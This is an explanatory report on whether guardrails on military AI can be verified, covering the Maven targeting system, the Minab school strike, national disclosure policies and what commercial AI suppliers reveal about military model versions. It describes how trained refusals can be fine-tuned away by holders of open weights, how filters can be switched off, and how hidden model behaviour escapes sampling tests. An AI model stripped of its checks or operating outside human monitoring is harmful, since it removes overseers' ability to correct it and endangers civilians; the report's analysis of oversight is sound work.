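# Can anyone verify the guardrails on military AI? Disclosure, testing and hidden purposes across rival states and commercial developers

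## What is a guardrail in military AI, and what would it take to know that it works?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to sort surveillance footage, draw up target lists, plan operations and, in some weapons, steer and fire. A guardrail is any rule or mechanism meant to stop such a system from doing something. It can be a sentence in a government policy or a lock in a chip, so we learn little from the statement that a system "has guardrails" unless we also know what kind they are, who controls them and who has checked them.

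Many states now have systems of this sort. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists examples from countries including the United States, China, Russia, Israel, Turkey, Iran and Ukraine, and notes that many of them use models and tools from civilian research. Their owners generally keep the details secret, which makes verification difficult. Verification means that an outside party checks, to an agreed level of confidence, whether a claim about a system is true.

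### A targeting aid that proposes strikes

The Maven Smart System is a US military program built by Palantir, a data-integration company. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), it combines satellite images, drone video, radar and other intelligence on one map. The version used by US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models scan the imagery and draw yellow boxes around possible targets. A user picks a target, the software ranks the forces that could strike it by time, distance and fuel, and the user orders the strike from the same screen. A language model (Anthropic's Claude, during the war with Iran) helps analysts interpret what they see and suggests courses of action. In the first 24 hours of that war, the United States used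 Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, which CSIS says is ten times as many as was possible before.

Maven is a decision-support system, in which software proposes actions and a person gives the orders. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. Its operator may therefore not know precisely what it will hit, or when and where, as the Turkish outlet Anews explains. Whether a weapon is autonomous doesn't depend on how much AI it uses. A remotely piloted drone can use a lot of AI and still leave every decision to its pilot, while critics of the usual American definition of autonomous weapons complain that it covers even naval mines.

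The border between the two is also moving. Rozouvan, in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, reports that parts of the software behind Maven can be automated to the point where a human only approves the target and the system connects sensor to weapon. International forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says that people routinely conflate the narrower categories too.

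A rule that applies only to "autonomous weapons" may not cover the Maven software at all. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would close this gap by including any system that needs machine learning to function and uses it to contribute to decisions about lethal force, even if the system only gives advice and a human is in charge. They count Project Maven, the wider program the software came from, as such a system.

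### Why nobody can read a trained model's rules

Much of Maven is ordinary software. Programmers wrote it line by line, and another programmer can read the code and find a rule like "if the target is on the no-strike list, block the order."

The models inside Maven were developed differently, through training. A language model is a program that takes in text and builds an answer by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. It contains numbers called weights, often billions of them, which determine how strongly each step of the calculation affects the next. Training sets the weights. A computer runs the model on an example, measures how far the prediction was off, adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this across an enormous body of text. Nobody chooses any single weight or writes the rules that result. Computer-vision models are trained in much the same way on images.

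Developers then adjust the result by fine-tuning it, which is a further and much shorter round of training on chosen examples. They commonly use fine-tuning to teach a model to decline certain requests. The trained refusal this produces is a tendency spread across the weights, with no specific line of code behind it. A system prompt, which does not change the weights, is a block of standing instructions in ordinary language that whoever runs the model places before each user's request (for example, "you assist intelligence analysts; do not recommend weapons").

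An inspector who obtained a model's weights would have a very long table of numbers. In *AI Verification*, a study of how inspectors might police an arms-control treaty on AI, Mittelsteadt (2021) argued that even the most talented engineers cannot decipher the software that machine learning produces. Researchers have since learned to identify some of the internal patterns associated with particular behaviours, but no one can read a complete list of what a model will refuse from its weights.

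An inspector can run the model and watch what it does, but this covers only a sample of possible inputs. For a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 text fragments, there are 10^500 possible prompts just 100 fragments long. A model that refused a request in ten thousand trials could still comply with a phrasing nobody tried. Vision models have a similar problem. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a targeting model that is trained on many landscapes but field-tested only in temperate Europe, and then does worse in the tropics without anyone noticing. The weights also leave out the system prompt and any separate filter, so even a perfect reading of them would miss part of what constrains the system.

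### Where the limits sit

A limit on Maven can sit in at least seven places, and different people hold the keys to each.

| Layer | Who sets it | Who can change it | What an outsider could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law and policy | Governments, by treaty or directive | The same governments | The published text, seldom a record of compliance |
| Contract terms | Supplier and buyer | Both, by renegotiation; either, by walking away | Little, unless a party publishes them or a dispute breaks out |
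| Trained refusals | The model's developer | The developer, or anyone else with the weights and the means to fine-tune | Published policies and the behaviour of the public version |
| Filters | The developer or whoever hosts the model | Whoever runs the servers, with no retraining | Almost nothing on a classified network |
| System limits | Commanders' staffs and engineers | Commanders, and their superiors | Old versions of the rules, not the current entries |
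| Human approval | Commanders, under military doctrine | Commanders, including through staffing and tempo | Official assurances, and investigations after a failure |
| Shutdown controls | Engineers and the buyer | Whoever maintains the software | A demonstration, if the owner stages one |

Policy is the easiest layer to inspect, since anyone can read the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09. Its text may change, however. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year. The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems, so it is debatable whether it applies to a program that only advises.

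Anthropic's terms of service restricted the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. According to CSIS, the Pentagon had accepted those terms but in 2026 demanded a contract that permitted "any lawful use". Restrictions like these don't prevent prohibited uses by themselves, but they give the supplier grounds to object if it finds out about a violation.

Trained refusals and filters act on the request itself. Refusals come from the model, while a filter is a separate program that checks the model's inputs or outputs and blocks some of them, so an administrator can switch it off without changing the model. An outsider can question the public version of Claude, but the copy on a classified network may have different fine-tuning, a different system prompt and different filters. If so, the public version is poor evidence of how the classified copy behaves.

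System limits are mostly ordinary code and data. A geographic boundary is a set of coordinates outside which the software rejects an order or the weapon will not fly. No-strike lists are better documented, because of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015). Under that instruction, the regional commander approves the list, the Defense Intelligence Agency checks it for database errors, and the command can remove a site it judges the enemy is using. The defense secretary or the president can alter whole categories. Nonmilitary schools belong to the most sensitive category, and staff must assume that a school inside a military base is a working school unless someone confirms otherwise. The instruction is marked "not approved for public release", but a copy is on a Pentagon website, so outsiders know fairly well how the rules stood a decade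 ago. Defense Daily, a trade publication, describes the instruction's successor as classified.

Officials most readily cite human approval as the guardrail for a system like Maven, but it can weaken without any change to the rules. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that officers supposedly review every target before a strike, and quotes a Chatham House researcher's worry that approval could become "a mere formality". Maven cut the time staff spent on target lists from hours to several minutes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Meanwhile, the Pentagon cut its civilian-harm teams by roughly 90 percent, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. Review by those teams had become routine but was never mandatory, so it could be dropped without changing policy.

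A shutdown control on a weapon is a way to abort an attack, while on Maven it is a way to cut off the software or one model within it. Even if the control works, people may be afraid to use it during a war if the military depends on the software. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, has conceded that the department depended on a single AI vendor and could not easily switch to others, and the president's order to abandon Claude gave agencies six months to do so.

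### Three separate claims

Anyone who vouches for a guardrail makes as many as three claims: that it exists, that it works, and that it does nothing else. Maven's record shows that one of these claims can be true without the others.

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The school stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told the Los Angeles Times that some Central Command staff had expected Maven, Palantir's software, to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir says that it is not responsible for identifying such problems and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. If the company is right, those staff were relying on a guardrail that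 did not exist. Palantir has since added a feature that re-reviews the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work says it has already caught some anomalies.

*US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) describes a different guardrail, citing CNN's sources. They said the Pentagon's target-development platform carried alerts on records that needed fresh verification. Senior commanders approved some of those strikes anyway, and two of the sources told CNN they did it for "expediency", according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. The alerts appeared as designed but failed as a guardrail because a commander in a hurry could proceed despite them.

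The no-strike list has a subtler weakness because the check compares database records, which can be out of date. The record for Minab still described a Revolutionary Guard facility, and an analyst's note about changes at the site was in a separate system, so even a check that ran flawlessly could have let the target through. The 2015 instruction directed commands to use imagery no older than 90 days (180 with a waiver) when estimating collateral damage, but a footnote says this implies no standard for updating the database.

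All of this comes from anonymous officials describing an investigation that the Pentagon hasn't released. Klare also cites earlier reporting in which officials blamed human error and thought new technology was an unlikely cause. The case is good evidence that checks were in place and did not prevent the strike, but much weaker evidence about how much Maven contributed.

No public evidence suggests that Maven contains a guardrail that works and also does something else, so this example is hypothetical. The Joint Chiefs of Staff let commands add unverified sites to the no-strike list at their discretion, which is sensible when a clinic might be in danger. Suppose an insider used that rule to list an enemy arms depot as a clinic. The list would still protect every school and hospital on it, and would pass any test of whether it did, but it would also shield the depot. An auditor could at least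 check the list line by line, which nobody can do with a refusal trained into a model.

A document or a configuration file can establish that a guardrail exists. Showing that it works takes more evidence, from trials and operational records. Showing that it does nothing else takes still more, because someone has to search for behaviour that nobody has described.

### Who needs to know what

A rival state cares most about whether a limit will hold in a crisis, and how quickly the other side could lift it. Mittelsteadt borrows a standard from Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who held that verification should catch a militarily significant breach in time for an effective response. A filter that an administrator can disable in minutes does badly by that standard, even if it worked well during the inspection. Telling a rival about a guardrail can also help the rival evade attack,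 because a government that knows which sites its enemy's software will never propose as targets can put its missile launchers there.

An ally is responsible for its own part in a joint strike. NATO allies already use Maven, and an ally that acts on a target from the system needs to know what checks the target went through and whether they satisfy its own legal duties. It can expect to see more than a rival would, because the 2015 instruction let US officers share it with foreign governments for combined operations, provided those governments did not pass it on. Partners without access to the American database might receive the no-strike list by e-mail or web posting, so an ally would also want to know how old its copy is.

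The purchasing military needs to know what it has bought, including how a guardrail could obstruct its work. From the buyer's side, a model that refuses a lawful request during an operation is defective. The buyer can run its own tests, which puts it ahead of the other audiences, but it may know little about how the supplier trained or fine-tuned the model. Having access to a model also doesn't guarantee understanding it. Two people familiar with Palantir's Pentagon contracts told the Los Angeles Times that it is not uncommon for users of such tools to form working assumptions that differ from the contract.

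The public needs enough information to judge whether a government followed its own rules and who is accountable if it didn't, but that doesn't require model weights or target lists. United Nations investigators concluded in September 2026 that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the Minab school was a military target. At that point the Pentagon had not published its own report, which had been nearly complete for several months, according to officials who worked on the investigation.

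## What do the American, Chinese and other militaries disclose about the limits on their AI?

Despite its silence about Minab, the Pentagon discloses far more about its AI rules than China or Russia does. It also has to let outside auditors check some of its work, so there is a public record of where officials have not followed those rules. China has told the United Nations in general terms that humans should control weapons, but it has published almost nothing about how its armed forces apply that principle. Judged by documented failures, the American military would rank among the worst, partly because so few others face audits the public can read.

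| | United States | United Kingdom | China | Russia | Israel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published rules | Directive on autonomous weapons, ethical principles, AI strategies | AI policy and a detailed internal directive | Position papers for the UN | Outline of a Defence Ministry "concept" | A statement on targeting tools, without the directives behind it |
| Named responsible body | Chief Digital and AI Office | Ministry of Defence, with a responsible officer in each branch | None named for limits on AI | AI department in the Defence Ministry | None named for AI as a whole |
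| Testing requirement | Yes, though officials can waive parts | Yes | Regulations exist, but only in public summary | Stated in general terms | None published for AI |
| Published results | Annual summaries for some weapons, little on AI limits | None for individual systems | None known | None known | None known |
| Outside oversight | Congress, its auditors, an inspector general | Parliamentary committees | No independent body | No independent body in practice | Courts and a state comptroller, with little published on AI |

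### The American directive and the softer guidance around it

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's 2023 policy on autonomy in weapons, is the most specific of the American documents. It requires designers to build weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander who understands how a weapon behaves and sends it to a particular area for a particular hour may have exercised enough judgment without approving each strike. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get further instructions from an operator.

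Developers must also test such a weapon under realistic conditions, including against an adversary who adapts to it. Three senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons before development starts and again before fielding. Operator-supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against sudden attack are exempt from this senior review. The deputy secretary can also waive it for urgent military need, but cannot waive the separate legal review.

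The public can read this procedure, but the Pentagon does not publish a list of the weapons that have gone through it. A law passed in December 2024 requires the department to report approvals and deployments of lethal autonomous weapons to Congress every year through 2029, so legislators get information that the public and foreign governments don't. The 2023 text may also soon be replaced, since the update ordered in June 2026 was due by September 3.

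The Pentagon relies on softer guidance for military AI that is not a weapon, which is most of it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the history of this guidance in *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026. In February 2020 the defense secretary adopted five ethical principles: AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" is the closest to a guardrail because it includes being able to switch off a system that starts behaving in ways nobody intended.

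In May 2021 the deputy secretary added six "tenets" for putting the principles into practice. One, warfighter trust, calls for testing and real-time monitoring. Another, requirements validation, calls for officials to write responsible-AI conditions into a system's specification before anyone builds it. A 2022 plan split the tenets into 64 pieces of work.

Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, doesn't regard the tenets as binding. "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day," she told NPR (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). She added that the department had signalled people should implement it.

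### "Imperfect alignment"

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth redefined "responsible AI" in a January 9, 2026 strategy memorandum from the Department of War (2026), the administration's new name for the Department of Defense. Under his definition, models should have no ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and they must be "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Officials had 180 days, until July 8, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

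Removing a supplier's usage policy, such as Anthropic's terms for Claude, leaves the law of armed conflict and the Pentagon's own directives in place, but the memo puts nearly all limits on military AI under the Pentagon's control. When a company's published terms forbid a use, the Pentagon needs the company's agreement to change them, and outsiders have some chance of noticing the dispute. The Pentagon can change its own policy without anyone else's agreement. Hegseth also told the AI office to bring all existing AI guidance, including the 2021 tenets, into line with the memo.

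In the memo's best-known sentence, Hegseth writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." In AI research, alignment means how closely a system's behaviour matches what people want from it. Hegseth does not define the term in the memo or say how much misalignment would be too much.

Hegseth has a reasonable argument for moving quickly. He thinks the United States is in a race, and a ship's crew that waits an extra year for a better missile-warning system is also in danger. But weighing the risk of delay against the risk of misalignment requires an estimate of both, and testing is the main way to find out how badly a system is aligned. Hegseth lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate where they inhibit rapid fielding. He wants new commercial models in use within 30 days of their public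 release, which leaves testers less than a month. He orders metrics for deployment speed, cycle time, usage and mission impact, and benchmarks for "model objectivity", but no metric for errors or failures.

The memo also creates a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. Directive 3000.09 isn't a statute, but it has its own waiver procedure, and it's unclear whether the board could set aside part of it. The memo doesn't require the board to publish its waivers, so an outsider could read every published rule and still not know which ones apply to a given project.

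In Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026), Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) argues that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI", because troops learn what a system can and can't do through testing. He therefore doesn't see responsibility and speed as competing goals. According to GAO, the Pentagon's own 2022 plan was similarly based on the premise that trust in AI systems would reduce hesitancy and so speed up adoption.

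In July, Acting Navy Secretary Hung Cao signed the seven-page Strategy to Weaponize Data and Artificial Intelligence, which took effect immediately, according to the U.S. Navy's *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The strategy repeats the Pentagon's judgment that adopting AI slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment, as The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk than imperfect alignment* reports. The Navy wants to run language models, and AI agents that carry out tasks on their own, directly on warships and with Marine units, including when an enemy has cut their communications. With communications cut, nobody ashore could monitor a system or switch it off.

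For a foreign government, the most important part of the Navy strategy may be a new "AI War Council". By the end of 2026, the council is supposed to be set up and to "pre-authorize wartime modifications" to the rules on data sharing, classification and AI deployment, according to DefenseScoop's *SECNAV Hung Cao unveils plan for Navy* (2026). Militaries often plan this way, and deciding wartime rules in advance is better than improvising them. But a rival that studies the Navy's peacetime limits can't assume they would still apply on the first day of a war.

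### What the auditors found

The October audit is the best public evidence on whether American officials follow their own guidance. The auditors asked ten parts of the department, including the Army, Navy, Air Force, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command, about one AI project each. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports GAO's finding that officials knew of 378 AI uses across the department in February 2026 and thought the true number was probably higher.

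Four of the ten officials said the requirements for their projects were not aligned with the responsible-AI tenets, KJZZ reports. Requirements formally state what a system has to do, so if they omit monitoring or a shutdown function, the contractor isn't obliged to build it and the tester has nothing to check the product against. The teams might still have added safeguards voluntarily. Most of the ten projects had taken at least initial steps towards the tenets, and some were at an early stage.

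Seven of the ten officials said that someone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, and three did not know. Six had identified risks in using their system in the field. This does not necessarily mean that their systems are more dangerous than the other four, because those six teams may have assessed risks more carefully, or the others may not have looked for any.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an Air Force respondent wrote that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics, and a Marine Corps respondent wrote that responsible-AI tools were not available on classified systems. If both are right, the Pentagon sometimes can't see how a model came to behave as it does, and it has fewer tools for checking models on the networks that handle its most sensitive work.

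The survey covered only ten of 378 projects, less than 3 percent, and relied on officials to describe their own projects. The auditors say the sample can't represent the department. EconoTimes reports that the survey ran from June to August 2025, although the auditors updated their project summaries through March 2026. The survey therefore mostly describes the department before Hegseth's memo and can't show whether the memo improved or worsened compliance.

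The findings about staff don't depend on the sample. The Responsible AI Division, which supports the tenets across the department, had filled three of its ten approved posts by February 2026. Officials told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was being reorganised. The council that coordinates this work between services did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and 29 of the 64 pieces of work in the 2022 plan were unfinished in April 2026, according to Military Times. Meanwhile, daily users of the department's generative AI platform rose from 80,000 at its launch in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June, according to The Decoder.

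The division's parent, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, used to report to the deputy secretary, but since August 2025 it has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering, according to GAO. The January memo puts the same under secretary in charge of the Barrier Removal Board. One official thus oversees both the people who write the guidance on responsible AI and the board that can waive requirements to speed up work. This could work if the official weighs both fairly, but it removes one route the AI office had for taking an objection higher.

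The Pentagon's weapons-testing office, DOT&E, has shrunk too. It oversees operational tests of major weapons and reports on them to Congress. Beginning in May 2025, Hegseth cut it from 126 authorised civilian positions to 30 and ended its contractor support within seven days, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. By February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 weapons efforts on a fast-track acquisition route. Its staff warned that the services could use such routes to avoid legally required tests. These figures aren't specific to AI, but new AI-enabled weapons are obvious candidates for fast tracks.

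Civilian agencies must submit inventories of their AI uses, but the Defense Department is exempt, according to an earlier GAO study of generative AI. Auditors are also limited in what they can publish. The Defense Department inspector general's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* covers how that office governs and buys AI, but the public version is redacted.

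The Pentagon accepted both of the October audit's recommendations, to write a charter for the council and to deal with the staffing gap. It had carried out neither by October 22, KJZZ reports. In September, three Democratic senators wrote that the department might be putting adoption ahead of governance. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* calls for limits in the next annual defense bill. If Congress turned some of the guidance into statute, the Barrier Removal Board could not waive those parts.

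### China's position papers and its military journals

China's public rules are diplomatic documents. In December 2021 it submitted a position paper on military AI to a United Nations conference on conventional weapons, in which it said that weapon systems should remain under human control. A Chinese working paper of July 2022 went further and divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. It listed five basic characteristics of an unacceptable weapon:

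- it is lethal
- no human intervenes or has control at any point while it carries out its task
- nobody can stop it once it has started
- it kills indiscriminately
- it can learn from its surroundings and expand its own capabilities beyond what humans expect

An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous, as long as humans can suspend it at any time and it complies with the law of armed conflict.

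How much China's rule forbids depends on whether a weapon must have all five characteristics to be unacceptable. The wording suggests that it must, in which case the rule covers almost no weapons. Few commanders would want a weapon that they can't stop and that kills indiscriminately, and indiscriminate attacks are already illegal. A drone that picks its own targets but has a working abort link would be allowed. If any one characteristic were enough, the rule would ban every lethal weapon, which can't be what China means.

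China's definition of an acceptable weapon is stricter than US Directive 3000.09, at least on paper. It requires that a human be able to suspend the weapon at any moment, which the directive does not require of every weapon. A drone that has lost its radio link could not meet that standard, so a People's Liberation Army (PLA) officer who took the Chinese text literally would have to keep such drones within radio range or stop using them when the enemy starts jamming. China has not published a military regulation that puts the principle into practice, so it is unknown whether any PLA officer is under orders to take it literally.

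Chinese state media summarized the regulations on testing military equipment that took effect in February 2022, but the full text is not public. China has published no test results for AI systems, no accounts of its legal reviews of them and no rules on who approves a target that software has proposed. It also has no counterpart to GAO that could survey ten PLA projects and release its findings.

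Researchers have tried to fill the gap by reading Chinese military journals, where officers and defence engineers write fairly openly about technical problems. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed 59 such articles. Many of the writers doubted that AI systems were trustworthy enough for combat. They complained of poor military data, vulnerable networks and sensors, and weak testing and evaluation. Some also worried that AI could make a crisis between states more dangerous.

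The articles were written before the current generation of models, so they are useful as history. They show that people in and around the PLA understood the reliability problem and could write about it publicly. They are weaker evidence about policy. An engineer who writes that testing is inadequate may be describing a real gap or arguing for a bigger testing budget, and the PLA may have acted on the complaint since.

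In July 2025 the *PLA Daily*, the Chinese armed forces' newspaper, ran a commentary warning that faulty humanoid robots could kill indiscriminately and calling for research into the legal and ethical problems. Meanwhile, the army has kept buying AI. Georgetown researchers who analysed thousands of public PLA procurement requests found it testing AI for unmanned combat vehicles, cyber defence, ship tracking and target acquisition, according to The Decoder. Procurement requests show what an army wants, but not whether the finished system passed its tests or entered service, or what limits it had in service. Outside access to Chinese research has also narrowed since 2023, when the country's main academic database cut foreign users off from theses and conference papers.

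The PLA's silence is only weak evidence that its AI lacks safeguards, because the PLA is secretive about nearly everything, including things it does well. How much we learn from silence depends on how often a military with good safeguards would also stay silent. Suppose we start out thinking it equally likely that a military tests its AI strictly or that it doesn't, and that every lax military would publish nothing. If 95 percent of strict militaries would also publish nothing, silence should lower our estimate that this one is strict from 50 percent to 49. If only 20 percent of strict militaries would publish nothing, the estimate should fall to 17 percent. These numbers are invented, but China is much closer to the first case.

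When asked, four American officials said their projects' requirements did not align with the tenets, which is direct evidence of a gap, though only in four projects. The three who didn't know about monitoring provide weaker evidence, since somebody else may well monitor their systems. No evidence of either kind is available for a PLA project. The public record therefore supports the claim that some American projects lacked certain safeguards in 2025, but not a claim that Chinese projects had more or fewer of them.

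### Russia, Israel and the United Kingdom

Russia set up an AI department in its Defence Ministry in 2022. The next year it gave a UN group in Geneva an outline of the ministry's "concept" for developing and using weapons with AI. Russian diplomats accept that humans should remain in control of such weapons and responsible for their use. They also insist that each state should decide what form this control takes, and they consider existing law sufficient. A rival therefore has little to check, because a Russian commander could satisfy the published principle with anything from approval of each shot to a time limit set before launch. Russia has not published test results that would show which methods it uses in Ukraine.

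Israel has disclosed little about its rules, but journalists have reported on its systems in unusual detail. In April 2024 the magazine *+972* and its partner *Local Call* quoted unnamed intelligence officers on Lavender, a system that scored people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants. The officers said they had sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving it, and knew the system was wrong in roughly one case in ten. The military replied that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. It has not published the directives that set out this examination. In both accounts a human checked the system's output, but the two sides disagree about how thoroughly. The directives alone wouldn't settle this dispute about practice. Logs of how long analysts spent on each target would be much stronger evidence.

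The United Kingdom comes closest to the United States in what it publishes. The Ministry of Defence released five ethical principles in 2022 in a policy called *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. In November 2024 it published the first part of JSP 936, an internal directive on dependable AI. The directive requires each defence organisation to name a senior officer responsible for AI, and teams to manage a system's risks throughout its life. Britain also says that it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them. A House of Lords committee took evidence on AI in weapons and published its criticisms in December 2023 as *Proceed with Caution*. Nobody has published a British equivalent of the October audit, project by project, so outsiders don't know how many teams follow these detailed rules.

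### Why weapons reviews stay secret

Legal reviews of new weapons should in principle answer many of these questions. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether its use would be illegal in some or all circumstances. China, Russia and the United Kingdom are parties to the protocol. The United States and Israel are not, but the Pentagon has required legal reviews of its weapons since the 1970s.

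A proper review of an AI weapon would describe what the system does, how often it makes mistakes and where it is lawful to use. Lawyers need test data to judge whether a weapon distinguishes soldiers from civilians, so the review bases the legal limit on technical evidence. This makes it one of the most useful documents an outsider could ask for.

States almost never release their Article 36 reviews of new weapons. Article 36 does not require them to, and the reviews draw on classified performance data and sometimes on a supplier's trade secrets. A published review can also help the enemy. Suppose lawyers approve an anti-ship weapon only for the open ocean, because testers found that it confuses small warships with fishing boats. An enemy who read about this sensible guardrail would know to keep its patrol boats among the fishing fleet. Governments may also have less respectable reasons,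 such as not wanting a court or a journalist to compare the review with what happened later.

Militaries do occasionally publish legal reviews of weapons, mostly simple ones. In 1997 *The Army Lawyer*, a US Army journal, printed a review of a combat shotgun, including the full legal history and reasoning. A shotgun's performance isn't secret and, unlike an AI system's, doesn't change with software updates.

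Secrecy hinders outsiders most when software is updated. If an update changes how a weapon behaves, the earlier legal review may no longer apply. A department that wants each new commercial model in service within 30 days of release could face that question many times a year. Outsiders can't see whether lawyers review each update or let one approval cover all later versions. They also can't tell whether a decision-support system like Maven had a weapons review at all, since a state may not count it as a weapon.

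A state could disclose some of this without helping an enemy. Britain and the United States have already publicly described their review procedures, and the International Committee of the Red Cross has long encouraged other states to do the same. A government could also say what kinds of software change trigger a new review, how many AI systems it reviewed in a year, and how many of those it rejected or restricted. Totals that name no systems would not show an enemy how to evade any particular system. But if a ministry had reviewed forty systems and restricted none, its parliament would have good reason to ask how thorough the reviews were. None of the five militaries is known to publish such totals.

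## What do commercial developers disclose about the models they supply to militaries?

AI companies publish much more about their models than defence ministries publish about their weapons, but nearly all of it concerns the versions that civilians use. OpenAI, Google, xAI, Anthropic and Meta have offered models to the American military. None appears to have published a safety evaluation of a military version.

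The military already uses these products on a large scale. The Pentagon's digital chief said in September 2026 that up to 2 million people a week were using its GenAI.mil platform, according to MeriTalk. In May, eight companies agreed to deploy their technology on classified networks "for lawful operational use", according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). The companies were OpenAI, Google, SpaceX (which owns xAI), Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Oracle and Reflection, a developer of open-weight models, which customers can download and run themselves. The Pentagon left out Anthropic, with which it was in a dispute over limits on Claude.

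### One model's route to a classified network

OpenAI has published an unusual amount about its classified work, so one of its models is the easiest to follow. With each major model, OpenAI publishes a system card describing the risks its staff tested for, the safeguards they added and the results. Anyone can check part of the card by prompting the public version of the model.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (February 28, 2026) lists three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social-credit scoring.

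Developers disclose little about models they supply outside their public product lines. OpenAI says it isn't giving the Pentagon a "guardrails off" model or one without safety training, but it doesn't say which model it supplies, with what system prompt, or whether anyone has fine-tuned it for military work. Its assurance rules out only the extreme case, since a model that refused half as often as usual would still count as safety-trained.

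OpenAI has published a few paragraphs of its contract with the Pentagon. They allow use of the system for "all lawful purposes", and their restrictions are narrower than the red lines. The model may not direct autonomous weapons on its own where the law, regulations or Pentagon policy require human control. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a human decision on each strike, so this clause may forbid very little.

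The company also says that later changes in law or policy can't loosen the agreement, because the contract refers to today's rules. In the published excerpt, however, the directive's date appears only in a sentence about testing. The sentence on autonomous weapons refers to "Department policy" without a date. The missing date could matter a lot because the Pentagon was due to revise the directive by September.

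On March 2, the two sides added a ban on "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from commercial brokers. An analyst who collected Americans' data by accident would probably not breach it. OpenAI also said that Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) would need a new agreement.

OpenAI's description of the deployment is more reassuring. It says the model runs in the cloud and not on "edge devices" (computers inside a drone, vehicle or sensor). The company argues that this makes fully autonomous weapons impossible, because they would need a model on board. OpenAI also says that it runs the filters itself and can update them, and that it has engineers with security clearances working alongside the government.

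Running a model only in the cloud doesn't rule out its use in an autonomous weapon. A weapon with a working data link could take its targets from a model in a distant data centre, and the definition of an autonomous weapon doesn't depend on where the software runs. Cloud deployment does make misuse harder when an enemy jams communications, but it also makes the product less useful in those conditions. The Navy now wants language models aboard ships that have lost contact with shore, so part of OpenAI's customer wants to escape the restriction that the company's best safeguard depends on.

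No public information shows what the filters block, how often they block it, or how much of the classified traffic OpenAI's staff can read. OpenAI usually publishes a new system card when it releases a new version to the public, but there is no public log of changes to the classified copy or its filters.

### Google, xAI, Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic was the first company to deploy frontier models on classified government networks, according to The Cipher Brief. In June 2025 it announced the Claude Gov models, which it said had gone through the same safety testing as its other models and refuse less often when working with classified material. So at least one developer has deliberately changed the trained refusals in a government version, though it gave no figures for the change. In 2024 Anthropic also published exceptions to its usage policy that allowed selected agencies to use Claude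 for foreign intelligence analysis.

In 2025, Google dropped its 2018 public pledge not to pursue AI for weapons. Later that year it launched Gemini for Government, and Gemini was the first model on GenAI.mil. xAI announced Grok for Government in July 2025 and offered custom models for national security customers. Both companies publish safety documents on their public models, but the documents don't show what the government versions will refuse.

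Meta's case is different because outsiders could download its Llama models. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but in November 2024 the company made an exception for American national security agencies and their contractors. A contractor with the weights can fine-tune a model on its own computers to remove refusals without Meta knowing.

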